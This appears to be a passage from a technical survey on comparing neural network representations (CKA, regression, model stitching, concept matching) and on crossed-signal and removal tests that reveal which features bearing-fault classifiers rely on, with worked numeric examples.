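CKA stays the same if a layer's activations are rotated, reflected, shifted or all multiplied by the same number, but it changes if they are stretched more in some directions than in others. Reordering the units is a special case of rotation and reflection, so two networks that differ only in the order of their filters score 1. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), in the experiments that introduced CKA, it could identify corresponding layers in copies of one network trained from different starting weights, while several older measures could not.

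Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a value at every position, so comparing these layers also requires choosing whether to average over positions or keep every value. Averaging discards the timing of the bursts, but keeping every value can make two networks that respond to the same strike rate look different if they encode that timing differently.

### Why high-variance activity can hide the decision feature

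In a simple example, two networks each have a layer of two units. The first network's activations are (10a, b) and the second's are (10a, c), where a, b and c are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variable a might be the overall strength of the vibration, b the strike rate and c the pitch of the ringing. The first network reports an outer-ring fault when b is positive, and the second when c is positive.

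Dividing all the products by N, which cancels in the formula, gives

- XᵀY: 100 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, so its squared norm is 10,000;
- XᵀX and YᵀY: 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so each has a norm of √10,001.

The CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although the networks have no decision feature in common.

CKA weights each match between two directions by the variance along both. The unit 10a has 100 times the variance of b, so it counts 10,000 times as much. An output layer can use b as easily as 10a by giving b a larger weight or, as here, by giving 10a a weight of zero. If the layers were (3a, b) and (3a, c), the CKA would still be 0.988, and with equal variances it would be 0.5.

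Standardising each unit to a variance of 1 fixes this example but not the general problem. If 100 units in each model carry copies of *a*, and one more unit carries *b* in one model and *c* in the other, the CKA is again 0.9999.

The example also assumes signals on which b and c vary independently. On a test set where both networks are always right, b and c must have the same sign on every signal, so they correlate. If their correlation is r, the CKA is (10,000 + r²)/10,001. This is between 0.9999 and 1 whatever r is, so CKA can't be used to tell whether the two cues are nearly identical or unrelated.

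The CKA score can also fall with almost no change in behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes work that altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with little effect on the network's functional similarity to the original.

### Regression and model stitching

A more direct method is to predict one layer's activations from the other's by linear regression and report R², the share of variance explained. In the example, the first layer predicts 10a perfectly and c not at all, so R² is 100/101, or 0.990. It is also common to compute R² for each unit separately and average the results, which gives about 0.5 for the same regression.

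The result of a linear regression between two layers depends on which layer is used to predict the other. A layer that retains everything about a signal can predict a layer that retains only the fault class, but not the other way round. Regression can also closely match layers that have a low CKA score, because it allows any linear map, including one that stretches a low-variance direction a hundredfold.

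This flexibility can hide differences between designs. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 image networks from six families, including supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers. It measured how well each method separated the families with d′, the gap between the average similarity within families and the average between them, divided by the typical spread. Linear regression scored 2.02. Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotations and reflections, scored 3.03. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two layers' tables of distances between inputs, scored 3.95. A later paper by the same group, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2026), reported 3.91 for linear CKA. Image networks of different designs therefore tend to arrange their inputs differently,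 even where a linear map can recover much of the same information. But each family contained different networks, such as a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, rather than retrained copies of one network, so these values don't replace a retraining baseline.

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer.
2. Join the early layers of the first to the later layers of the second with a small trainable connection, often a single linear layer.
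3. Freeze everything else and train the connection to classify the signals.
4. Compare the accuracy of the joined network with that of the second network on its own.

Stitching is less vulnerable to irrelevant high-variance activity, because the connection can discard it. Its weakness is that the connection is trained on the labels. Suppose b and c both predict the fault in the training recordings. The later layers of the second network use c, but the connection can supply b in its place. The joined network then classifies correctly, even though one of the original networks used the strike rate and the other used the pitch.

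Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated this kind of failure on real networks in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched together models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. Noise can work if each class has its own cluster, because the connection then only has to move each cluster to a region that the later layers assign to that class.

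Two remedies change how the connection is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training it to reproduce the second network's activations, without using the labels. In the example, this would expose the difference if b and c were uncorrelated, because the best prediction of c would be zero. But if they were positively correlated, the prediction would be a scaled-down b with the correct sign, and the joined network would still succeed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the problem arises because the standard method ignores which input changes each network is insensitive to. Its modified method relied much less on shortcuts in tests on two image datasets.

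### High representational similarity implies functional similarity, but not the reverse

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, relate the two kinds of similarity through information theory. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct label. The representations are functionally similar if neither contains information about the label that the other lacks:

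I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

They are representationally similar if the same holds for the whole input:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

The second condition implies the first because the label is a function of the input. The converse is false, since two networks can keep the same information about the label but discard different details of the rest of the input. By the same argument, two layers that are functionally similar on a detailed task are also similar on a coarser one. For example, layers that are similar for distinguishing healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults must also be similar for distinguishing healthy bearings from damaged ones.

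These quantities are hard to estimate, so the experiments used two practical scores. Functional similarity was the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the network supplying the later layers. Representational similarity was the R² of a map from one layer to the other. For a two-way score, the paper used the lower of the scores in the two directions, because stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other.

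Almudévar and Ortega trained or collected 58 image networks with 14 architectures and made 12,459 comparisons between layers. They counted functional similarity as high when the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95. They plotted the probability of high functional similarity against R², their measure of representational similarity, for which they set no threshold. As R² approached 1, this probability approached 1 for all three kinds of map. Many pairs of layers with a low R² also had high functional similarity.

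The guarantee applies only at the limit. In the two-unit example with uncorrelated cues, R² is 0.990, but no linear connection can supply the second network with c, so the stitched network would do no better than chance. The image networks presumably gave better results because their decision features accounted for a sizeable share of the variance.

Accurate fault classifiers are also almost guaranteed to be functionally similar in this sense. If a network classifies every recording correctly, its last hidden layer determines the label, and no other layer can add information about the label. Any two perfect networks therefore satisfy the first definition, whichever cues they use. The study also didn't compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones, and it included no transformers, so its results don't show how well the relationship holds between a ResNet and a transformer.

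### The same function with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a hidden layer has in a case simple enough for algebra. Their network has two layers and no nonlinear step:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but leaves every output the same. The networks that fit the training data as well as possible can be divided into four types.

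| Solution | What it minimises besides the error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall function W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activations and the output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers | Fixed by the training data |

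To show that hidden activations can be almost arbitrary, the researchers constructed a solution whose activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

A similarity score can also depend more on the type of solution a network uses than on the function it computes. In regression comparisons between networks with different functions, R² was highest when the predicting network was a least-squares solution. The layers of such a network can retain a lot of irrelevant information about the input, which helps them predict almost anything.

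The two restricted types matter because real training may favour them. If small random errors disturb the weights, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X now holds the inputs, one per column. Errors in the second layer's weights are multiplied by the hidden activations, and errors in the first layer's weights by the second layer's weights, so unnecessary activity is costly. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this loss. Neither robustness to noise in the input nor low error on new data has the same effect. In the two-unit example, the activity 10a serves no purpose, and pressure towards robust weights would shrink it. Training methods that keep weights small may therefore make layer comparisons more meaningful, although the proofs cover only linear networks.

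Even then, matching layers don't imply matching decision features. Suppose two networks each receive two numbers, x₁ for the strike rate and x₂ for the pitch, which are equal in every recording. Network A computes h = x₁ and network B computes h = x₂. Their activations are identical on all the data, so CKA and R² both equal 1 and stitching works perfectly. On a signal with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, their outputs are opposite. With suitable scaling, both are minimum representation-norm solutions, because that condition doesn't constrain how a network responds when x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in the data.

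A third network, h = (x₁ + x₂)/2, would be more robust to input noise than A or B, because independent noise in the two numbers adds half as much squared error to its output. Adding noise to the recordings during training might therefore encourage fault classifiers to use several cues at once, but comparing layers on the original recordings would not show whether it had worked.

### Disagreement among measures

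CKA is one of many similarity measures, and they often give different results. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 of them on image, language and graph networks. In three of the six tests, they used groups of networks and could say in advance which networks should be more alike. Two other tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in outputs among retrained copies of one network, and the last compares layers within a single network. In the test closest to the bearing problem, they added artificial shortcuts to the training data. The shortcut always revealed the correct label for one group, was random for another, and was partly reliable for the rest. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups.

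The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on 100 classes of photographs. The first numeric column gives the rank correlation between the measure and the differences in the networks' predicted probabilities. The other columns show how well the measure separated the groups, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Output differences | Shortcuts | Random labels | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
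| Linear CKA | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SVCCA | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Jaccard similarity measures how much an input's nearest neighbours in one layer overlap with its nearest neighbours in the other. SVCCA keeps each layer's strongest directions and finds combinations of them that are correlated between the two layers. Over all the tests, Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

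The perfect shortcut scores show that several measures can tell apart networks that base their decisions on different features. However, Klabunde and colleagues recorded the activations on test images with random shortcuts, so the shortcut and the real content of the image pointed to different labels. Cues are not separated in this way in ordinary bearing recordings. The measures also did worse on the shortcut test with BERT, a language network, on film reviews, where CKA scored 0.38 and the best measures 0.64. Except in the test on layers within a single network, all the comparisons were between networks of the same architecture and used only the last hidden layer.

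The correlations in the first column are weak, so among retrained copies of one ResNet, knowing which pairs had the most similar layers gave only a rough idea of which pairs had the most similar outputs.

### Whether models converge on shared representations

If capable networks all ended up with the same representations, equal accuracy would be better evidence of shared reasoning. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one processes images and another text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the evidence for this came from two statistical effects.

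First, CKA rises with layer width, even when the layers are unrelated. Two layers of independent noise, each with d units, have an expected CKA of roughly d/(n + d) when compared on n inputs. For 512 units and 100 signals, that is about 0.84. The effect is usually smaller in real networks, because their activations are correlated and behave like those of a narrower layer, but it still inflates the scores of wider networks.

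The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks provide more pairs, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network so that its rows no longer match the other's, recompute the score many times, and find the value τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

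s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With τ = 0.85, an observed CKA of 0.90 is rescaled to (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33. When a study reports the maximum over layers, each shuffled score must also be a maximum over layers.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. Some of the increase in agreement on the overall arrangement may still be real, since linear CKA kept a correlation of 0.45 after calibration.

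The debate concerns large models trained on broad data, and neither conclusion readily extends to small networks trained on a few dozen bearings. The correction is still useful, but the shuffling needs more care with bearing data. Shuffling all signals tests only whether two layers have anything in common, and any two accurate classifiers will pass because both separate the fault classes. Shuffling within each class tests whether the layers share more than the label. Shuffling within each bearing also removes any similarity that arises because both networks recognise individual bearings.

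### Matching concepts between two networks

A single score can't show what two layers share. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method called RSVC that breaks the comparison into concepts:

1. Choose a class, cut the images that either network assigns to it into patches, and record the activations A₁ and A₂.
2. Approximate the first network's activations as A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a concept, and U₁ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch.
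3. Predict the columns of U₁ from A₂ by a regression that favours using few units.
4. Correlate the predicted and actual values for each concept. A low correlation means that the second network's layer does not contain the concept in a linear form.
5. Repeat in the other direction.

The researchers tested the method by planting a concept in one of two ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise bird species from photographs. In the first network's training images, a pink square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, and on no others. In the second network's, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help identify any of them. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test images. The second network's activations did not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about zero), but they predicted two other concepts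 well.

The paper uses a replacement test to find out whether unshared concepts matter. The test swaps one column of U₁ for the version predicted from the other network, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the first network. Because regression always loses some information, the baseline is the same swap with values predicted from the first network's own activations. If the output changes more than in the baseline, the first network's output depends on information that can't be linearly predicted from the second network's layer. In the paper's results, replacing a poorly predicted concept changed the output when the concept was important to the decision and had almost no effect otherwise.

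One comparison used a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with roughly equal accuracy. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but a few important ones were poorly shared. For the class "barbell", one ResNet concept responded to hands lifting a bar. The closest prediction from the transformer responded too much to weight plates and too little to people. This comparison is much more informative than a CKA score, and it goes some way towards identifying decision features because the replacement test changes the activations and measures the output. However, the concept's name is a human interpretation of a set of patches, and the transformer might represent the same thing nonlinearly.

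RSVC should transfer to vibration signals with two changes. Each patch would have to span several strikes for a concept to represent the strike rate. Each concept would also have to be shown through the envelope spectra of the segments that activate it most, because people can't recognise a fault from a raw waveform.

### Testing for the same algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks carry out the same algorithm, which is the strictest sense of "the same reasoning". Their test doesn't require knowing what the algorithm is. They first make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks implement the same algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. The resulting congruity score is 1 when a network is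 closer to its own variant than to the other network half the time, as expected by chance, and 0 when it is always closer to its own variant.

They measured congruity between transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore use different algorithms, and comparing their layers can reveal the difference.

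The method also worked on trained language models. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia models use different mechanisms to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

For those models, Sun and Toneva already knew which components mattered. Nobody has published an equivalent analysis of a fault classifier, so a researcher would first have to find out which filters can change without affecting the diagnosis. The answer depends on the test signals. If the strike rate and the pitch always occur together, removing the filters for one may leave every diagnosis unchanged, even though the resulting "variant" would use a different decision feature from the original.

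### Layer comparisons of fault classifiers

No published study seems to have used CKA, regression or stitching to compare bearing-fault classifiers across the architectures discussed here. However, the concept tests by Decker and colleagues imply that, on their simulated signals, a linear regression from LeNet's last hidden layer to the ResNet's would leave some of the variance unexplained, though perhaps only a small part. In those tests, a linear classifier clearly separated the simulated fault frequencies in the ResNet's last hidden layer but not in LeNet's. If a linear map could reproduce the ResNet's activations exactly from LeNet's, a linear classifier could have separated the frequencies in LeNet too.

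Once the networks are trained, a full comparison would take little compute. Six copies of each of the five designs make 30 networks and 435 pairs. With four layers from each network, that comes to 6,960 CKA scores, each requiring only a few matrix products. The retraining baseline works as it does for predictions, with 1 − CKA as the distance. To avoid choosing between layer pairs, a researcher could also use the measures from *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026), which combine several layers of each network before comparing them.

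The results should cover more than one dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarities between image models carried over from one dataset to another depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. Fault classifiers usually share an objective, but CWRU and Paderborn differ so much in variety that similarities found on one may not hold on the other.

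The number of signals may be the main practical limit. Keeping the chance level of CKA below 0.05 for layers of 512 units could take nearly 10,000 signals, according to the noise formula above. Cutting the recordings into more segments would provide that many, but the Paderborn segments would still come from only 32 bearings.

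## Altering the signal to see which feature each model follows

If the strike rate and the pitch of the ringing always change together in the recordings, a network that follows only the strike rate will label every recording the same way as one that follows only the pitch. Their test accuracy will therefore be the same, even with more recordings of this kind. To distinguish them, a researcher has to create signals in which the two features indicate different faults.

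Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, worked out the logic for images. They arrange images in a grid with one axis per feature. The training images all lie on the diagonal, where every feature indicates the same class, but the test images cover the whole grid. With K features and L classes, a network's accuracy for feature k is the share of the grid on which its label matches that feature's class:

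acc_k = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[ f(X with features i₁, …, i_K) = i_k ]

where the sum runs over all cells. If this is 1 for one feature, it is exactly 1/L for every other, so no network can score perfectly for two features.

One study trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer from ten random starts each. On pictures of simple shapes, all three designs relied mainly on colour, although shape, size and orientation predicted the class equally well. On photographs of faces, all three relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. Networks of different designs can therefore rely on the same feature, at least when one feature is much easier to learn. But these three features did not fully explain the networks' accuracy on the faces, so the networks probably also used some unlabelled feature.

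### Removing, keeping and crossing features

In a removal test, a researcher takes one feature out of a signal and checks whether the model's label changes. They can remove the strike rate by moving the bursts to random times without changing their number or shape. They can remove the pitch by replacing each burst with a click that contains all frequencies equally.

A retention test keeps one feature and removes the rest, for example by playing clicks at the BPFO in plain noise instead of the machine's background vibration. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a test of this kind on a network trained on images that contained both a symbol and a statistical pattern. The network was 97.46% accurate on similar images, 96.17% on the pattern alone and 33.26% on the symbol alone.

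A crossed-cue test uses a signal that combines the strike rate of one fault with the ringing of another. The table shows how four kinds of network would respond to it.

| The network's rule | Strike rate removed | Pitch removed | Crossed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strike rate matters | Fails | Correct | Class of the strike rate |
| Only the pitch matters | Correct | Fails | Class of the pitch |
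| Either is enough | Correct | Correct | Depends on their relative strength |
| Both are necessary | Fails | Fails | Possibly neither class |

If a network can identify a fault from either of two features, tests that remove one feature at a time would, on their own, suggest that it uses neither. Masking narrow frequency bands can mislead in a similar way. *PNN* (2025) masked parts of the vibration spectrum and recorded the change in a network's class score. With narrow masks, many small components each contributed to the score for one fault, so masking them one at a time would understate their joint importance.

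### A crossed bearing example

The following example is an illustration with invented resonances. At 30 rotations a second, the outer-ring recordings ring at 2.8 kHz and the inner-ring recordings at 3.4 kHz. To make a crossed signal, a researcher cuts the bursts out of an outer-ring recording and pastes them 295 samples apart instead of 446, which gives the inner-ring strike rate at 48,000 samples per second. The reverse edit spaces inner-ring bursts 446 samples apart. (Simulating impulse trains with the same mismatched values would also work.)

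| Signal | Strikes per second | Ringing | Network that follows the strike rate | Network that follows the resonance band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outer-ring fault | 107.55 | 2.8 kHz | Outer | Outer |
| Ordinary inner-ring fault | 162.45 | 3.4 kHz | Inner | Inner |
| Crossed | 162.45 | 2.8 kHz | Inner | Outer |
| Crossed | 107.55 | 3.4 kHz | Outer | Inner |

The two networks agree on all the ordinary signals and on none of the crossed ones.

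Before using the crossed signals, the researcher should check that each has the intended strike rate. Its envelope spectrum should have a peak at the new rate and none at the old one.

The edit also changes the energy of the signal. Raising the strike rate from 107.55 to 162.45 a second produces 51% more bursts. Multiplying each burst by √(107.55/162.45), or 0.81, restores the total energy of the bursts but makes each one weaker. No edit can preserve both the total energy and the strength of each burst, so it is best to make both a scaled and an unscaled version and check whether the model labels them differently.

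The bursts from an inner-ring fault also grow stronger and weaker once per turn. If the pasted bursts keep their original strengths, a network that follows this variation could appear to follow the resonance. The researcher can make all bursts equally strong, or treat the variation as a third feature and test all eight combinations.

Even then, the answer may depend on how strong each feature is. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that, in images where texture and shape conflicted, a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background texture became stronger. A bearing test should therefore repeat the crossing at several levels of ringing and noise.

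Crossed signals could also show which clues the network with an extra output for the fault frequency uses to estimate that frequency. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* reports that this output's average error on Paderborn is below 15% of the gap between the BPFO and BPFI, although the network's 16-millisecond inputs contain very few strikes. The paper suggests that the output relies on the decay of the ringing and similar clues. If so, the output should barely change when only the spacing of the strikes is altered.

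### Scoring many signals and comparing retrained copies

For each network, let R be the share of crossed signals that receive the class of the strike rate, and B the share that receive the class of the resonance band. The rest receive some other label, such as healthy. The network's preference is

P = R − B

which runs from 1 for a network that always follows the strike rate to −1 for one that always follows the band. If a network labels 120 of 200 crossed signals by strike rate, 50 by band and 30 as healthy, P is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

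The set needs equal numbers of both crossings, so that a network that labels every strange signal as an outer-ring fault has P = 0. With more crossings of one kind, that network's labels would look like a preference for one feature. If a large share of the labels are "healthy", the edit may have destroyed both features.

The retraining baseline applies here too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six ResNets follow the strike rate on 80, 75, 71, 66, 64 and 58% of the crossed signals, and six transformers on 61, 52, 48, 44, 35 and 30%. The averages are 69% and 45%, a gap of 24 percentage points. Of the 462 ways to divide the twelve networks into two groups of six, only the actual division and one other give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 2/462, or about 0.004. A researcher who had trained only one network of each kind might have picked the ResNet at 58% and the transformer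 at 61%, and concluded that transformers follow the strike rate more often.

Averages can also hide differences, because two networks that each follow the strike rate on half the signals may do so on different halves. The disagreement rate on the crossed signals, compared with the same retraining baseline as before, would show this. Networks can disagree on the crossed signals even if they score perfectly on ordinary recordings.

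### Why removal and crossing can give different answers

Image researchers have used both kinds of test on the same question and reached opposite conclusions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the networks mostly chose the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one feature at a time, measured how much accuracy fell, and concluded that the networks rely strongly on local shape.

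The results don't strictly contradict each other. A crossed test shows which feature a model follows when two features indicate different classes, while a removal test shows how much the model's ordinary accuracy depends on each. But *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with the removal test as well. One edit may reduce accuracy more than the other only because it destroys more useful information.

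They put both edits on a common scale by measuring how well fixed, handcrafted features still separate the classes. If J is the ratio of the scatter between classes to the scatter within them, the damage is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

When the edits did equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suppresses texture, than from distorting the shapes. Matching the edits by damage therefore reversed the conclusion about shape.

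The same correction would help with vibration signals, but its results would depend on the reference features. If these were only the average power in each frequency band, moving the strikes to random times would count as almost no damage to the signal. A fair scale for bearing faults would also need to include the envelope spectrum.

### The SKF study

Researchers at the bearing manufacturer SKF ran the clearest published test of this kind on fault classifiers. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021) trained two convolutional networks on spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Each spectrogram covered half a second of signal. On 12 CWRU classes, defined by the position and size of the damage, the smaller network (69,644 trainable parameters) scored 94.8% and the larger one (6,463,180) scored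 96.9%. SKF's own dataset had six sizes of outer-ring defect, from 0.1 to 8 mm, and a healthy class that neither network could recognise.

Grad-CAM maps highlighted horizontal stripes, meaning frequencies that stayed strong throughout the recording. The researchers suspected that these were resonances of the test rig, so they altered the spectrograms in two ways:

- They replaced each frequency's row with its average over time. This removes any rhythm but keeps the average strength of each frequency.
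- They scaled every row to the same energy. This removes the average frequency profile but keeps the changes over time.

Averaging over time barely affected either network's accuracy on either dataset, but equalising the rows reduced it drastically. Liefstingh and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned average frequency profiles, which depend on the machine and the sensor, and that the networks would not work on other machines. When they grouped the Grad-CAM maps for a given CWRU defect, the groups matched the sensor positions.

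This is the best published evidence that two fault classifiers with similar accuracy rely on the same feature. The edits affected both networks in the same way, even though one has 93 times as many parameters as the other. But an average frequency profile is so broad that one network could depend on ringing at 2 kHz and the other on ringing at 3 kHz, and the edits would still affect both equally. The evidence is also limited because both networks were convolutional and the edits had no retraining baseline.

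The spectrogram input may explain much of the result. Each column covers 256 samples, or 21 milliseconds, which is long enough for two or three strikes. A new column starts every 128 samples, or about 94 times a second, so the columns can represent rhythms only up to 47 Hz. Both CWRU fault frequencies are far above that. The spectrograms had therefore lost most of the information about strike rate before the researchers altered them, so the study can't show what a network trained on raw signals would use.

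A frequency profile was also especially useful on CWRU, because each fault class probably came from a single damaged bearing that a network could recognise.

### Newer perturbation studies

*IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a crossed test. It uses vibration signals from the Paderborn rig and a convolutional network with an F1 score of 0.99. The method splits a signal into components, ordered from fastest to slowest oscillation. It then finds the most similar training signal from another class and copies that signal's components into the original, one at a time, until the network's label changes.

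The label changed for all 50 test signals, but the method almost guarantees this, because once it has copied every component, the signal differs from the one in the other class only by a slow trend. It would be more informative to run the same replacements on two networks and record which component changes each label. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the components match what the classifier uses.

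Their method also can't separate strike rate from pitch. The component that contains the ringing also contains the timing of the bursts, so copying it changes both. A researcher would have to edit the timing within the component to make the crossed signals described above.

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) removed frequency bands from recordings of machine sound, then trained and tested an anomaly detector on what remained. Low frequencies proved essential, while removing some other bands slightly improved detection. Retraining made the altered recordings familiar to the detector, but a new network may learn to use information that the original did not use. The test therefore measures how much useful information the remaining bands contain, not which bands the original network used.

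*Illusion of Explainability* (2026) deletes bands from the input of trained networks that identify crops from satellite data. It also retrains networks from scratch on selected bands and compares the results across seeds with an exact permutation test. Fault studies could adopt the same design. No published study seems to have run a full crossed test on bearing-fault classifiers of different architectures.

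### Why a fall in accuracy under a new load is not enough

Changing a machine's load also alters its signals, and accuracy often falls. El Joulani, Kalganova and Pamela (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Space Analysis for Robust Motor Fault Diagnosis*, report that a convolutional network classifying motor faults from the electric current was 100% accurate with no load, 91.73% accurate at 2 newton-metres and 53.19% accurate at 4 newton-metres.

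The abstract suggests that one trained network failed when the load rose, but the results section describes networks trained and tested separately at each load. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the faults were harder to distinguish at 4 newton-metres, and gives little evidence of what the no-load network had learned.

Performance also varied by class. At 4 newton-metres, the F1 score was still 0.98 for inner-ring bearing faults, but only 0.66 for an unbalanced rotor, 0.29 for a healthy motor and 0.13 for a misaligned shaft. Whatever the network used to detect bearing damage still worked, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

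Even if a single network's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 53%, we could not tell from the drop which feature it follows, because load changes several properties of the signal at once. It slows the motor slightly, which lowers the strike rate, and changes both the force of each strike and the strength of the ringing relative to the noise. A network that follows the strike rate and one that follows the resonance could both fall to 53% for different reasons.

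Stable accuracy is no better as evidence. The CWRU tests by Vieira and colleagues suggest that a network can keep a near-perfect score under a new load just by recognising individual bearings.

### Altered signals may be unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a network's response to an altered signal may not reflect how it treats real ones. Liefstingh and colleagues found that one of their networks labelled random noise as an outer-ring fault with very high confidence. A few classes had kept some accuracy after the researchers equalised the rows, but for the outer-ring fault this may be only because the network gives that label to unfamiliar input by default.

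One remedy is to raise the strike rate from 107.55 Hz in steps of a few hertz and record the rate at which the outer-ring logit falls below the inner-ring logit. The training data already contains small shifts in timing because real balls slip.

A small change to a signal may still be unrealistic. In *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*, Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual samples of CWRU and Paderborn signals until a group of ten networks gave a chosen fault probability of 25, 50 or 75%. Their optimisation method succeeded on every signal, with an average change of only 16 to 29% of the signals' standard deviation.

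Alavi and colleagues used 4-millisecond segments of the Paderborn data, while outer-ring strikes at 1500 rpm are 13 milliseconds apart. No segment contained two such strikes, so their edits changed the fault probability without changing any strike rate. They judged realism by closeness to the original signal and left checks of the envelope spectrum to future work. To test which feature a model follows, the researcher should choose one physical property to change rather than let an optimiser change whatever affects the output most.

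Control edits address the objection more directly. If removing a resonance band changes the output, the researcher should also remove other parts of the signal with the same energy. Let s be the outer-ring logit minus the inner-ring logit, x_A the signal without the band, and x_1 to x_m the control signals. The effect specific to the band is

effect = (1/m) Σⱼ s(x_j) − s(x_A)

In an invented example, s is 6.0 for the original signal, 1.5 without the band and 5.2 on average for the controls. The effect is 5.2 − 1.5 = 3.7. Comparing with the original signal instead would overstate it as 4.5.

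*Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) used a similar control on vibration spectrograms. Hiding the parts with the highest attribution scores changed the classifier's confidence more than hiding an equal share chosen at random. Equal shares of a spectrogram can contain very different amounts of energy, so hiding random parts with the same total energy would be a stricter control.

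Tests with crossed signals need a control for the editing itself. The researcher should cut out the bursts and paste them back at their original spacing. If the predicted label changes, the network is reacting to traces of the editing. As a further check, the researcher can swap in bursts from another recording of the same fault. The label should again stay the same, since neither the strike rate nor the class of the ringing changes.

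The most convincing remedy is to record new signals on a test rig. At a shaft speed of about 2,720 rpm, a bearing with the CWRU geometry and a pit in its outer ring would produce 162.45 strikes a second, the same rate as an inner-ring fault at 1,800 rpm. A network that applies a fixed cut-off to the strike rate would report an inner-ring fault. A network that relates the strike rate to the shaft speed would correctly report an outer-ring fault, but so might one that recognises the ringing.

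To test whether a model follows the resonance or the strike rate, the researcher could bolt a weight to the housing. This would shift the resonance without changing the strike rate or disturbing the bearing.

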